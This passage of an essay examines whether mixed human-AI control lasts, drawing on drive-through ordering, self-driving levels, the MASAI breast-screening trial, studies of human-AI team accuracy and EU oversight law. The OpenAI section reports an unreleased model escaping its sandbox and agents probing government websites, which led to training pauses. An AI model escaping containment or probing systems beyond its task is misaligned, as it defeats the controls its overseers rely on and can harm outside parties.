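McDonald's is a clearer example of going back to human control. Ivanova reports that the company tried automated ordering at its drive-throughs for three years, then ended it after mistakes that included an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, only one in four AI projects had produced the promised return. Companies may therefore have abandoned many mixed arrangements without making the news, though the survey is from 2025 and predates much better models.

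### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's developers have also taken back some control from the systems they build. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that it paused training again in September, for the second time in three months.

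Later that month OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

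The pauses were brief. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the second from September 20 to October 1, and the company released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Some new rules outlasted the pause. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

These rules look more like a renegotiation of the arrangement than an end to it. People gained authority over a few important decisions, and the agents kept doing the work between those decisions. The reviews were only weeks old in early December, so nobody can yet tell whether they will survive a close race with a competitor. They could also remain compulsory but lose their influence. OpenAI could check for that by counting how many models its reviewers delay or send back, although a low count might only mean that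 developers had learned what the reviewers wanted.

### Drivers on standby

Carmakers have had particular trouble with one kind of mixed control, known as Level 3, in which the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Audi developed a Level 3 system for its A8 and gave up on it in 2020. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, but in January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the company was leaving it out of the revised S-Class because of low demand and high costs.

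Mercedes turned its attention to a system that can steer through city traffic but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The industry has so far deployed fewer cars with a standby driver, who can look away but must take over when asked, than cars that need either constant supervision or no driver at all. This is the closest parallel to Williamson's early view that middle forms are unstable.

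The likely reason is that a standby driver combines many of the drawbacks of both alternatives. The car has to be safe enough to drive unwatched for at least several seconds, which requires expensive sensors, and the owner still can't go to sleep. But General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce a system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Better technology may make the arrangement cheaper, or carmakers may use it as a step toward removing the driver.

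### Breast screening

The best evidence for a mixed arrangement comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support.

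*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's results, including the final results on interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

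The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, so the trial shows only that AI support did no worse on this measure. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Its final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), concludes that health services may consider adopting the system.

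MASAI can't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary because it had no group screened by AI alone. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* used a model to estimate the effect of removing human readers. Screening by AI alone missed the fewest cancers but produced 4,097 false alarms, and the resulting tests made it more expensive. AI with human readers gave the best value for money. In this model, radiologists therefore help mainly by preventing unnecessary tests, and that benefit would shrink if the AI became better at ruling out cancer.

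The AI is already improving. In a study of past Norwegian screenings, the version MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If a program screened 100,000 women and found 600 cancers, about 77 of them would be among the mammograms that only one radiologist reads with the older version, compared with about 39 with the newer one. The radiologist would read roughly the same number of mammograms to find half as many cancers, which makes it harder to stay attentive, much as in the contracting paradox.

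The two versions did equally badly on interval cancers, each giving the top score to only about 45% of them. So a person, or a better AI, might still find cancers that both miss.

Hospitals can also add AI without removing anyone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone and kept the AI from swaying their first reading. But it saved them no reading time, so a hospital short of radiologists has good reason to prefer the MASAI arrangement.

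Automation has already gone further in some medical tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The system met the targets set with the American regulator. Screening for one eye disease is a narrow task, but so are many of a doctor's daily tasks.

### Whether people and AI do better together

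MASAI compared a mixed arrangement with people alone, but a bank or hospital deciding whether to automate also needs to compare it with AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. That is a little over two points on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

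Combining people and AI improved the result when the people were better at the task, and made it worse when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating content. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, adding a person should make the result worse in more mixed arrangements. But these experiments used older AI, and few divided the work in advance, as MASAI did. Usually a person saw the AI's answer and then decided.

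The later results that Sánchez reviews fit this pattern. In a randomized trial of diagnosis from written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it. This was a single trial, and a real patient, unlike a written case, may give a doctor information that never reaches the AI.

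People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting the AI when it is wrong. Readers in the studies Sánchez covers became much less accurate when the AI made a bad suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Pilots have the same problem with older kinds of automation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% when pilots could have caught the mistake from information in front of them.

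The physicians with GPT-4 might have done better by deferring to it, while the mammogram readers needed to know when not to defer. Simply trusting AI more or less therefore isn't the remedy. A person with the final say adds little if they can't tell these situations apart. The MASAI trial avoided part of the problem by using AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read.

#### What happens to people's skills

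The clearest warning about skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when AI pointed out possible growths in real time, compared with 40.4% without it. But in another study, doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely.

If the AI caused that fall, a clinic that switched it off would find adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than it did before adopting AI. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain the fall. Sánchez considers the evidence too thin to establish how large such losses are or how long they last. Doctors might recover the skill within weeks of working without AI.

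### Laws that keep a person involved

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it is usually right. The Act's original timetable applied its rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed keeping the oversight duty but delaying its start, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring.

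Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted fully automated decisions with significant effects on people since 2018. Regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around the rule. According to the World Economic Forum, the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to assess the relevant data.

An inspector can check a reviewer's authority much more easily than the reviewer's knowledge. A bank can show the inspector the button that lets an officer reject a loan, but a log full of approvals could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking its work. The World Economic Forum's opinion article suggests that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system. Banks could test this by planting errors. If officers caught 60 of 100, the bank would have evidence of real oversight, but if they caught 14,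 roughly the rate for Anthropic's testers, the inspector would know that the role had lost most of its influence.

### The long-run records that are missing

Researchers don't yet seem to have followed a large group of mixed regimes from beginning to end, as Mata and Portugal did with joint ventures. Without such a study, nobody can calculate a hazard rate or say which ending is more common. The study would need a long follow-up, because if mixed regimes ended at the rate implied by Ankura's ten-year median for joint ventures, only about 13 of every 100 would end within two years. The study by He and colleagues covers 28 months but only one company, and Anthropic's data on experienced users cover about five months.

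The sample matters as much as the length of the study. As with alliances, successes get more publicity than failures, so news reports will miss many returns to human control. The businesses that share detailed records are likely to be those pleased with their results. Researchers would need to select arrangements as they begin and track them whatever happens, even after they seem to have ended, since a company may bring its AI back when a better model arrives.

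Changes in how people work with AI are harder to interpret than the changes in the Portuguese study because the AI itself improves. Partners in a joint venture may learn over ten years, but a bank's AI vendor can replace the whole system in an afternoon. If loan officers review fewer loans in the arrangement's third year, they may have grown complacent, or the new model may deserve more trust. He et al. had a similar problem. They couldn't separate the effect of new models from the effect of developers' growing use of AI because both changes happened during the same months.

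Comparing arrangements that began at different times would help show why they end, as it would for joint ventures. If banks abandon human review in the same calendar year, just after a much better model appears, the model is the more likely cause. If they abandon it after the same number of years of use, complacency or lost skill becomes more plausible.

Each bank would need to record four figures every month: the share of loans the AI decides alone, the share of its recommendations that officers change, the share of planted errors that officers catch, and officers' accuracy in judging a random sample of loans without AI. Changes in the first figure would show a shift in who decides. If officers caught fewer planted errors while their unaided accuracy stayed the same, they would probably be paying less attention. If both fell, they would probably be losing the skill, and the bank would need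 to retrain them before it could safely go back.
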